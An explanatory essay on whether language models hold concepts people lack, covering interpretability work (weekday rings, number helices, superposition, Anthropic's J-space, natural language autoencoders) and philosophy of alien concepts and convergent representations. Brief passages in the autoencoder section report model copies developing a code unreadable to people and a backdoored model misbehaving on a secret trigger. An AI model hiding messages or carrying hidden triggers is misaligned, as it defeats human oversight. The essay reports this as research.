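In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When they grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, one group in the small model GPT-2 produced a ring of weekdays, and others produced rings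 of months and of twentieth-century years.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, adding days is a rotation, and each day is a step of about 51.4 degrees. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is four steps along, at 205.7. Adding four more days turns another 205.7 degrees, to 411.4. That is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday. On a straight line numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the same sum would give 8, which is past the end of the week.

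The circle needs two dimensions that can't be separated, because each coordinate limits the other. A point at the far right, for example, has to be halfway up. By contrast, the latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent, so a model could store them as two unrelated features.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the layer's activity for that word to its average. In a question about which day is four days after Friday, replacing Friday's point with Monday's should move the answer from Tuesday toward Friday. In early layers, these replacements changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity did.

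These two models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day. The experiment doesn't show that they find the answer by rotating. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only eight of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

Points between the days on a ring could also represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "Monday" alone did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much.

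Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the point for Wednesday along the ring. This had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving the point off the ring, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours. When they moved around the ring in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is seven separate states arranged in a circle. In the model, the days work as seven ordered categories, as they do when people use a calendar.

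### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which captures both their repeating cycles and their steady increase. People's judgments of musical pitch produce a similar helix. On a helix that completes one turn every ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 lie above one another, as notes an octave apart do on the pitch helix.

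A model can add two numbers on such a helix by adding their angles and their heights. For 27 + 15, the final 7 is at 252 degrees and the final 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. The heights add up to 42, which distinguishes the answer from other numbers ending in 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" method. They altered the models' internal activity and found evidence that the helix plays a part in addition and subtraction.

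People learn to add column by column and carry the one. The models have the same concept of a sum but represent it differently, so an unfamiliar representation doesn't imply an unfamiliar concept.

### More features than dimensions

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. Each feature is stored as a direction, and a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Superposition makes it hard to find concepts by looking at a network one number at a time.

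The idea works even in two dimensions. Suppose features A, B and C each have a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far its current activity extends along that feature's direction.

| What is present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the network discards negative readings, it recovers A perfectly when only A is present. When A and B are both present, they interfere, and each reading falls to half its correct value. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. "Penguin" and "mortgage" could share space and rarely interfere, because few sentences involve both.

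Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks built for the purpose. It is now a common working assumption and the reason sparse autoencoders use dictionaries with more entries than a layer has dimensions, but it isn't established for large models. Engels and colleagues revised it to allow features that need several dimensions, such as the weekday circle, and said it was still unclear whether the revised version was the best description. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, still called superposition a hypothesis in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

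If superposition is common, a single number in a layer may help represent penguins, mortgages and many other things. The number would look meaningless to a person even if every feature involved were familiar. A pattern that nobody can interpret is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept people lack.

### The proposal of xeno-representations

A stronger possibility is that some features would remain unfamiliar even after researchers separated them correctly. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call such a feature a xeno-representation, meaning a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. An idea doesn't qualify if people can understand it once they see it, even if they were unlikely to think of it themselves, so any AlphaZero concept that grandmasters can learn from examples is not a xeno-representation.

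The proposal depends on separating identifying a representation from interpreting it, though the two usually go together. Researchers identify a representation when they can find it reliably, measure how strongly it is present and alter it with predictable effects. They interpret it when they can express the distinction in human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can identify a representation without interpreting it. For example, they might know which proofs, melodies and conversations activate a pattern, and how the model's answers change when they suppress it, without being able to say what it represents.

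Researchers may have found mostly familiar concepts because of how they search. Training a probe requires examples that somebody has already labeled. Another common method starts with a personality trait that people can name, then finds a direction for it by comparing the model's activity on text that shows the trait with its activity on text that doesn't. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but researchers usually judge them by the features that people can interpret. If a researcher looks for 20 human concepts and finds 18, the result doesn't show how many other distinctions the model uses.

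Pierucci and colleagues compare the failure to find alien concepts in language models to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens. The search methods could explain this failure, but so could the training. Language models learn to predict human text, and further training rewards them for answers that people like. Human categories are useful for both, so models are likely to acquire them.

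The search methods also can't explain everything, because some of them find patterns that people can't name. For example, people couldn't interpret most of the least widely shared dimensions that Mahner's team found in image models, although those dimensions may be mixtures of familiar properties.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber possible descriptions. They count any set of a layer's possible states as a property, such as the set of all states in which a model is likely to refuse a request. A description is a finite string of symbols in words, mathematics or code.

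The argument uses a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. We can number every finite description that picks out a property, starting with the shortest. If the layer has infinitely many states, we can assign a different state to each description. We can then define a new property that includes each assigned state exactly when its description leaves that state out. The new property differs from each described property in at least one state, so no finite description picks it out.

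A real model has a finite number of states, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. With N states, there are 2^N properties. Anyone with enough time could describe each property by listing the states that have it, as in the table of sets for the fruit bowl.

For a language model, the lists would be extremely long. A layer that holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 possible states, a number with 19,729 digits. Specifying a typical property takes about one yes-or-no answer for each state, far more answers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever wording can shorten only a tiny share of these descriptions, because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) strings of k bits or less. Most properties of a real model's states are therefore too long to write out, but it doesn't follow that any of them is impossible to describe.

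Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the infinite version gives a strict gap and the finite version gives a gap in complexity. They are less careful in their abstract, where they claim to show that the possible distinctions in a language model exceed what finite human descriptions can cover. They also accept that most properties are arbitrary sets that no model uses, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any distinction that people can't interpret.

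Even in its infinite version, the argument doesn't apply to the distinctions a model uses, because each of them has a finite description. A model is a file of numbers and a program that runs it, so any distinction it computes can be described by the file together with a phrase such as "the states for which this part of the program gives an output above 0.5". For a model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each, the file is about 16 gigabytes.

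Nobody would understand a distinction by reading 16 gigabytes of numbers, but people might grasp it through a concept of manageable size. Counting properties doesn't show whether they could. The argument that there are more properties than finite descriptions also applies to sets of points on an ideal ruler, so it gives no particular reason to expect unfamiliar concepts in language models.

### How researchers could find one

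The tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose are more useful than the counting argument. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, across different prompts and sets of data.
- Altering it changes the model's later processing or its output in a specific way.
- Attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the structure itself stays the same.

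The second condition requires controls, because almost any large change to a network will disrupt it. Researchers should compare the effect of changing a candidate pattern with that of a random change of the same size. They should also find candidates in one set of data and test them in another, since a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some strong matches by chance. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary matched understandable features of the input but had little effect on the model's computation.

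The third condition is the hardest to establish. Labels may fail because people lack the concept, because the pattern mixes several concepts, or because nobody has yet thought of the right label. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter. It would seem arbitrary at first, but anyone could understand it once somebody noticed the rule. No number of failed attempts can therefore prove that a candidate is impossible to interpret, and it can lose its status if somebody later succeeds.

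Pierucci and colleagues also suggest looking between familiar concepts. If a model represents love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as two points in the same space, there is always a point halfway between them, and people have no idea what it would mean. The researchers say that this midpoint matters only if the model uses it, which it may not. In the work on weekdays, Llama 3.1 8B seems to make no special use of the points between Monday and Tuesday, even though it represents the two days as neighbors on a circle.

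Distinctions that lack a human word may be easier to find in models that aren't trained mainly on text. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a network trained on its signals could learn stable distinctions between smells that no language has named. Groups of networks that learn to cooperate might also develop such distinctions. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, such networks developed a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. However, a code that people can't read may still carry only ordinary distinctions, such as color and shape.

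The paper gives no confirmed case of a xeno-representation, only a catalog of hypothetical ones with names such as "echoid" and "latent attractor". No later study appears to have confirmed one, but the proposal is very recent, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against their existence.

### What a model is ready to put into words

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach and looked for the parts of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. For each entry in the model's vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which direction in a layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce that entry, either immediately or later in the text. It averages across 1,000 text samples, so the direction reflects a general readiness to produce the word rather than its role in one sentence.

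The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few of these directions, typically up to 25, can form together. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space of successive layers, although neither was in the sentence.

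The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but it has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then swapped one concept for another using only one of these parts. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

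With the J-space suppressed at the strongest setting, Claude could answer almost none of the questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also still used correct grammar and recalled simple facts.

Most features in the other 90% of the activity, outside the J-space, seem to concern grammar and bookkeeping. People often have words for these, so this activity is probably not mainly a store of alien concepts. A model can use a familiar distinction without being ready to report it. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective although the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. The word appeared there when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next.

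The lens has directions only for single entries in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss concepts that take a phrase to express. Its output also uses only existing words, so if a model used a distinction that had no word, the lens might show a puzzling mixture of related words or nothing at all.

### Translating activity into text and back

Longer descriptions can cover more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One describes a layer's activity in a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training favors descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

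They score the result as

1 − (average squared error / variance of the activity)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a few paragraphs of text can preserve much of the variation in a layer's activity.

The descriptions can reveal things researchers didn't know to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

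The descriptions also contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. False claims usually fit the general topic, and claims that recur at several nearby points in the text are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust the recurring themes more than the details.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Before the researchers started training both copies on ordinary summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. The two copies had apparently developed a code they could use but people couldn't read. Training on the summaries kept later descriptions readable, but it may also have made the system more likely to describe everything in familiar terms.

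The descriptions fail to capture between 20% and 40% of the variation, but scores were still rising slowly with more training, and each description had to fit within about 500 words and pieces of words. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's activity is beyond words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, so a model's failure to describe something doesn't show that people lack a concept for it.

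### New words for model concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words where existing ones don't fit. They added a word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

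These demonstrations show that a coined word can control a model, but not that it can express a concept people lack, because people already have concepts of length and variety. A word for a xeno-representation would let researchers refer to it and ask the model to use it, but they would still have to learn from examples what the word means, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's moves.

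## Whether one mind's categories can be translated into another's

Researchers can coin a word for a pattern in a language model before anyone understands the pattern. Whether the word counts as a translation of the pattern depends on what a translation has to do. Philosophers disagree about this, and about whether a mind could sort the world in a way people could never translate.

### Whether a wholly untranslatable scheme makes sense

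In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that a mind's entire way of sorting the world is untranslatable. People who believe in such minds usually say that these minds have different concepts that fit the evidence as well as ours do. Davidson replied that a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is true. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language of mostly true sentences that nobody can translate. But we can't say what makes a sentence true in another language without translating it. For example, explaining that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if snow is white requires translating the German into English.

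The argument also has a practical side. Suppose explorers meet creatures that make complicated noises. To find out whether the noises are a language, the explorers have to match them to the circumstances in which the creatures make them, such as when it starts to rain. If every attempt failed, the explorers would have no reason to think the noises were sentences.

Translation can also fail for only a few words. In Davidson's example, a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a "yawl", which is another kind. The friend may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat. We choose the explanation that makes better sense of everything else the friend says and does. To do that, we have to assume that the friend is right about most things. Davidson concluded that there is no clear line between having different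 concepts and having different beliefs.

Davidson's conclusion about partial failure of translation is much weaker than his conclusion about total failure. It allows another mind to have some categories that we lack, as long as we share enough with it to notice the gap. All the animals and networks that researchers have tested share that much with us. Davidson's argument is also about languages, and a pigeon can show how it sorts photographs without having a language.

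Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), saying that what we can recognize is a poor guide to what exists. He imagined a world whose inhabitants never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that they could understand everything in the world.

### Languages with unfamiliar kinds of words

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, begins the book *Alien Structure* (2024) with a story about an explorer on a faraway planet. Its inhabitants have successful science and technology, but their words fit none of our linguistic categories, such as noun, verb or adjective. The explorer teaches some of them a human language. They learn when to utter its sentences, but still find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties, as those sentences seem to require.

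In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) counts a language as alien only if it has kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, that no familiar language has. Having words we can't translate is not enough. Predicate logic, for example, is alien relative to propositional logic because it adds new kinds of expression. Propositional logic treats "Socrates is wise" as a single unit, which it can only join to other whole sentences with words like "and" and "or". Predicate logic splits the sentence into a name and a predicate, so it can also express that someone is wise.

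By this standard, most differences between minds are not alien. A word for a mixture of ultraviolet and green light would be one more predicate, like "red". Unusual grammar isn't enough either. Mahant's (2025) review of the book, also titled *Alien Structure*, describes an invented "flat" language in which every word is of the same type and a sentence is a string such as "αβγ". According to what Eklund calls the disguise objection, this is really a familiar language, because we can paraphrase the sentence as "α, β and γ stand in a certain relation". Eklund doesn't accept that argument, but agrees that a flat grammar doesn't make a language alien.

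The objection makes it hard to give a convincing example. If someone explains an alien sentence in familiar words, a critic can reply that it was familiar all along, but without an explanation, readers may suspect that it means nothing. Eklund instead makes the general argument that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the languages people happen to know included every possible kind.

That is a good reason to think alien languages are possible, but not to think that anyone needs one to represent the world. Eklund also suggests that reality may have a structure that only an alien language can present, although ours can describe it. The sentences "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are true in the same circumstances, but the second seems to introduce an extra object, the number zero. Someone who doubts that numbers exist will say that the first presents the facts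 better. Similarly, English might describe alien structure as "whatever the inhabitants' sentences are about" without laying out its parts.

Eklund also considers the possibility that reality contains both familiar and alien structure, or that it has no such structure of its own, so that both kinds of language would suit it equally well. Differences between languages sometimes correspond to nothing in the world. For example, the word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, but bridges themselves have no gender.

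### Coining a word for "flurg"

Suppose angels speak an alien language with the word "flurg". In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) introduces a new English word, F, which refers to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg", if it refers to anything. People often coin words like this. For example, we can give the name "Pete the Robber" to whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday, and then talk about Pete without knowing anything else about him.

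Eklund had anticipated this strategy, known as piggybacking, and replied that even if F and "flurg" refer to the same thing, they don't represent it in the same way. Richardson asks what "the same way" could mean. It can't mean the visible form of the words, because we can decide what any mark displays. For example, we could let the crossbar of the letter "A" stand for Socrates, the rest of the letter for wisdom, and the join between them for the fact that Socrates is wise.

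"The same way" could instead mean the same logical form, the underlying arrangement of a sentence's parts. "Socrates is wise" has two parts, while "Socrates instantiates wisdom" has three. Richardson responds by stipulating, more boldly, that F has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the form of "flurg" a good representation.

This stipulation is the weakest step. Richardson can't explain how the two forms correspond, because doing so would assume we can express the alien structure in familiar terms. Richardson accepts that the stipulation may be impossible to carry out in practice, and argues only that nothing obvious makes it impossible in principle. But someone who writes "the same melody as on that record" on a blank sheet of music has referred to the melody without writing down any notes. F may similarly refer to flurg without expressing its structure.

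Richardson's positive proposal, which distinguishes two kinds of understanding, survives this objection. A person who understands a sentence indirectly knows what it means in the sense of knowing which thing it is about. A person who understands it directly hears it and immediately has the thought it expresses. A human visitor might learn the angels' grammar and converse successfully with them, yet understand "flurg" only indirectly. Richardson therefore calls a language alien if directly understanding all of it requires cognitive resources that familiar languages don't use. For example, a language that a speaker can understand directly only by forming mental images would be alien if no familiar language requires imagery.

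On this account, people lack a cognitive capacity, not expressive power. Similarly, English can state how five variables interact, but people in experiments could not grasp such an interaction as a whole. Cases that involve the senses are less clear. People could coin a word for ultraviolet mixed with green, detect the mixture with an instrument and predict which feeders a hummingbird will visit, without seeing the color. People blind from birth use the word "red" competently, so it isn't obvious that seeing a color is part of what its word means.

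### When one mind's concepts determine another's

Piggybacking requires a speaker whose words we can borrow, and most non-human minds don't speak. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead when one mind's internal variables are certain to contain the information in another's. They start from a problem Quine popularized, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have very different internal structures.

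Suppose Alice and Bob watch somebody flip a bent coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, they consider every possible bias equally likely. Alice explains the results with a latent variable, a quantity that she infers but doesn't observe, which is the coin's probability of landing heads. Bob may explain them with some other variable. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

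- Mediation: given the variable, the parts of the data are independent. Someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first.
- Redundancy: each part of the data is enough to recover the variable. With a 70% coin, the share of heads in a batch of 1,000 is between 67% and 73% about 96% of the time, so either batch gives the bias closely.

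In symbols, where X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the variable and f₁ and f₂ are some functions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Other variables can meet one condition and fail the other.

| Variable | Makes the batches independent | Recoverable from either batch |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Closely |
| Which side came up more often in the first batch | No | Nearly always |
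| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No, only from the first |

Knowing that heads came up more often doesn't make the batches independent, because 900 heads in the first batch would still predict many more heads in the second than 510 would.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of batches, and that each of their variables makes the batches independent once its value is known. Alice can then be certain that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable, whatever it is, could work out the value of hers if and only if hers can also be recovered from each batch alone.

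To see why, suppose that Bob's variable didn't determine whether Alice's variable was high or low. Either batch alone is enough to determine Alice's variable, so the two batches must always indicate the same value. But given Bob's variable, the batches are independent, like two separate coin tosses, so if both values were still possible, the batches would sometimes indicate different ones. Since this can't happen, Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

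Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use the full record of either batch as his variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be recoverable from each batch alone. This also means that the theorem covers some differences in how minds represent the same data. A mind that remembers every flip and a mind that keeps one number can both meet the mediation condition, and anyone can estimate the number from the remembered flips.

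The guarantee works in only one direction. Suppose Bob's variable combines the position of a weight inside the coin with the name of the factory that made the coin. The position of the weight determines the bias, but Alice can't work out the factory from the bias. But if both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are close to fair.

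### Minds that observe different things

The guarantee requires the two minds to observe the same two parts of the world and make the same predictions about them, though they can disagree about other things. Suppose Alice can see the coin and Bob can only hear it land. If heads and tails make different sounds, Bob has the same information as Alice under different labels, so the guarantee holds, although somebody still has to match the sounds to the sides. If both sides sound the same, nothing Bob hears depends on the coin's bias, so no variable he infers from the sounds will determine the bias.

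Animals with different senses can usually observe some of the same things but not others. A person and a hummingbird can both find out whether a feeder holds sugar water, so the theorem could apply to variables that explain this shared observation. It can't guarantee a translation of the bird's distinction between green light and ultraviolet mixed with green, which look the same to a person. Instruments such as ultraviolet cameras can fill such gaps by adding to what people can observe.

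Minds can also observe the same things and predict differently. A grandmaster and AlphaZero, for example, may expect different results from the same chess position. The theorem doesn't cover the concepts behind such a disagreement, and these may be the ones people most want to translate.

Even when two minds agree, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the parts of the data share some quantity precisely and are otherwise independent. Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium, because any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know it, the detailed motions of molecules in distant regions are roughly independent.

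Everyday categories fit these two conditions less neatly. If we know only that an animal is a bird, we can still learn something about its feet from its beak, since a bird with a duck's bill probably has webbed feet. "Bird" therefore fails the mediation condition. "Mallard" explains more of the relationship between beak and feet, but it is harder to infer from the feet alone. Nobody has shown that the categories people use most often are the best compromise between the two conditions.

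Wentworth has also proposed a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at much the same high-level concepts. The theorem supports this indirectly. A natural latent contains no more than a mind needs to explain what the parts of its data share, so a mind with limited capacity should favor natural latents. It also contains all the information that every part reveals on its own, so a mind that has to cope with missing observations should keep track of it. Wentworth and Lorell offer these as reasons to expect convergence, not as proof. They also point out that even when a translation exists in principle, the two minds still have to discover which words refer to which variables. The translation may also be impractical, because one variable can determine another through a calculation that nobody could carry out.

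In 1688, William Molyneux proposed a human test of translation between senses when he asked whether a person born blind who later gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect that such a person couldn't do so at first but would soon learn to match what they saw to shapes they knew by touch. They cite evidence that children born blind do learn this quickly after gaining sight. The children have something to match because shape, unlike color, can be both felt and seen.

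### Whether neural networks converge

Huh and colleagues, who focus mainly on neural networks, hypothesize that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and they propose that better networks recover more of that world.

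The usual measure compares the networks' similarity spaces. Researchers give both networks the same items, find each item's k nearest neighbors in each space, and calculate

score = average of (number of shared neighbors / k)

If a lemon's two nearest neighbors are a lime and an orange in one network, and a lime and a tennis ball in the other, the lemon scores one half because the networks share one of the two neighbors. A language model can't take in photographs, so Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to image models and the captions to language models.

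Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar embeddings. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models. The highest score between the two kinds of model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the two models shared, on average, about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbors. That is well above the roughly 0.01 that two unrelated networks would score on the 1,024 items, but most neighbors still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

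Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favors simple solutions. They also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealized world where every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. They acknowledge that real observations don't do this, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". When they replaced short captions with more detailed ones, agreement between language and image models rose, as would be expected if shared information limits agreement.

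### What remains after recalibration

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. One is width, the number of values in an embedding. Some of the networks compared represented each item, a picture or caption, with about eight times as many values as there were items, so unrelated embeddings matched partly by accident. This mainly affects global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the similarities between all pairs of items. The other cause is depth, the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances of a high score.

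Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. The score that shuffled data rarely exceeds, at most about 5% of the time, becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose a small network scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a calibrated score of 0.17, so the large network scored higher only because of its size.

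Across 204 pairs of language and image models, calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its global similarity score (CKA) from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85, but the distances between neighbors did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are close to one another. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical maps would also have identical neighbors.

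However, the global measures in this comparison also depend on exact similarities, while the nearest-neighbor score depends only on which items are neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compared the networks' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, by counting how many links two networks had in common. This agreement survived calibration in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

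You et al. then required the lengths of the shared links to match too. At a setting where a 10% difference in length removes about three fifths of a link's credit, the nearest-neighbor score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. As the settings became stricter, both scores fell much further and larger models gradually lost their advantage. The networks seem to match in which things they treat as related, but not in how alike they treat those things as being.

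The tree score, used to test global structure, is not fully independent of the nearest-neighbor score. The tree includes every link between an item and its single nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of it. This overlap helps explain why the two scores had a correlation of 0.968. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

Agreement on neighbors may also be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the collection of items grew, agreement between image and language models on the single nearest neighbor fell by a factor of 50, while agreement between models of the same kind fell by no more than a factor of two. A dog's nearest neighbor in a small collection may be the only other dog, but a large collection can contain thousands of dogs, and image and language models apparently differ on which one is nearest. They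 may share something like the everyday category "dog" without sharing the finer similarities within it.

### Agreement with people and the role of human data

None of these scores involves human judgments, so networks could agree with one another while all differing from people in the same way. VGG-16 and four other image networks, for example, all gave more weight to appearance than people did when choosing the odd one out. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could even converge on a distinction that people have no concept for.

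Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of agreement occur together. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions most widely shared among image models predict human similarity judgments well, and also predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area that helps recognize objects. Captions can't explain the match with macaque brains, because macaques don't read them. The match could reflect the structure of objects, or features of primate vision that influenced how people built cameras and chose photographs.

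Shared human data probably explains part of the agreement between image and language models. People write captions about what they notice in pictures, so both kinds of model learn from human attention. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other image models did. But image models that learn without captions or labels, such as DINOv2, also agreed with language models, so agreement doesn't require either. Even those models learned from photographs that people took, usually of things that interested them. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

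Huh and colleagues built one map of colors from how often colors appear together in pictures, and others from language models. Both kinds of map roughly matched the arrangement people perceive. The language models could have learned this arrangement from people's descriptions, but the picture map used only the colors in the pictures. However, the pictures again came from cameras designed for human eyes.

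Networks may also resemble one another because of their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data. CKA can be high for unrelated networks, so the comparison needs some caution. Still, it shows that similarity between two trained models is weak evidence of learning unless researchers also measure untrained ones.

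Learners that don't rely on human descriptions provide better evidence that the world can cause convergence. AlphaZero arrived at roughly the human values for chess pieces without seeing human games, and two separate models of DNA developed closely corresponding embeddings. But these learners had narrow tasks with a clear structure, so neither result shows that a learner without human data would develop categories like "chair" or "game".

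Even if two networks had identical similarity spaces, that wouldn't settle what they represent. Suppose a pattern in a network becomes active for horses, and also for cows in poor light. It might represent horses, in which case the network sometimes makes mistakes, or it might represent "horse, or cow in poor light", in which case it is always right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't distinguish such readings, because they measure only how representations vary together. It suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses a representation. If a robot approaches a cow with a saddle and turns back once the light improves, that is some reason to think it had mistaken the cow for a horse.
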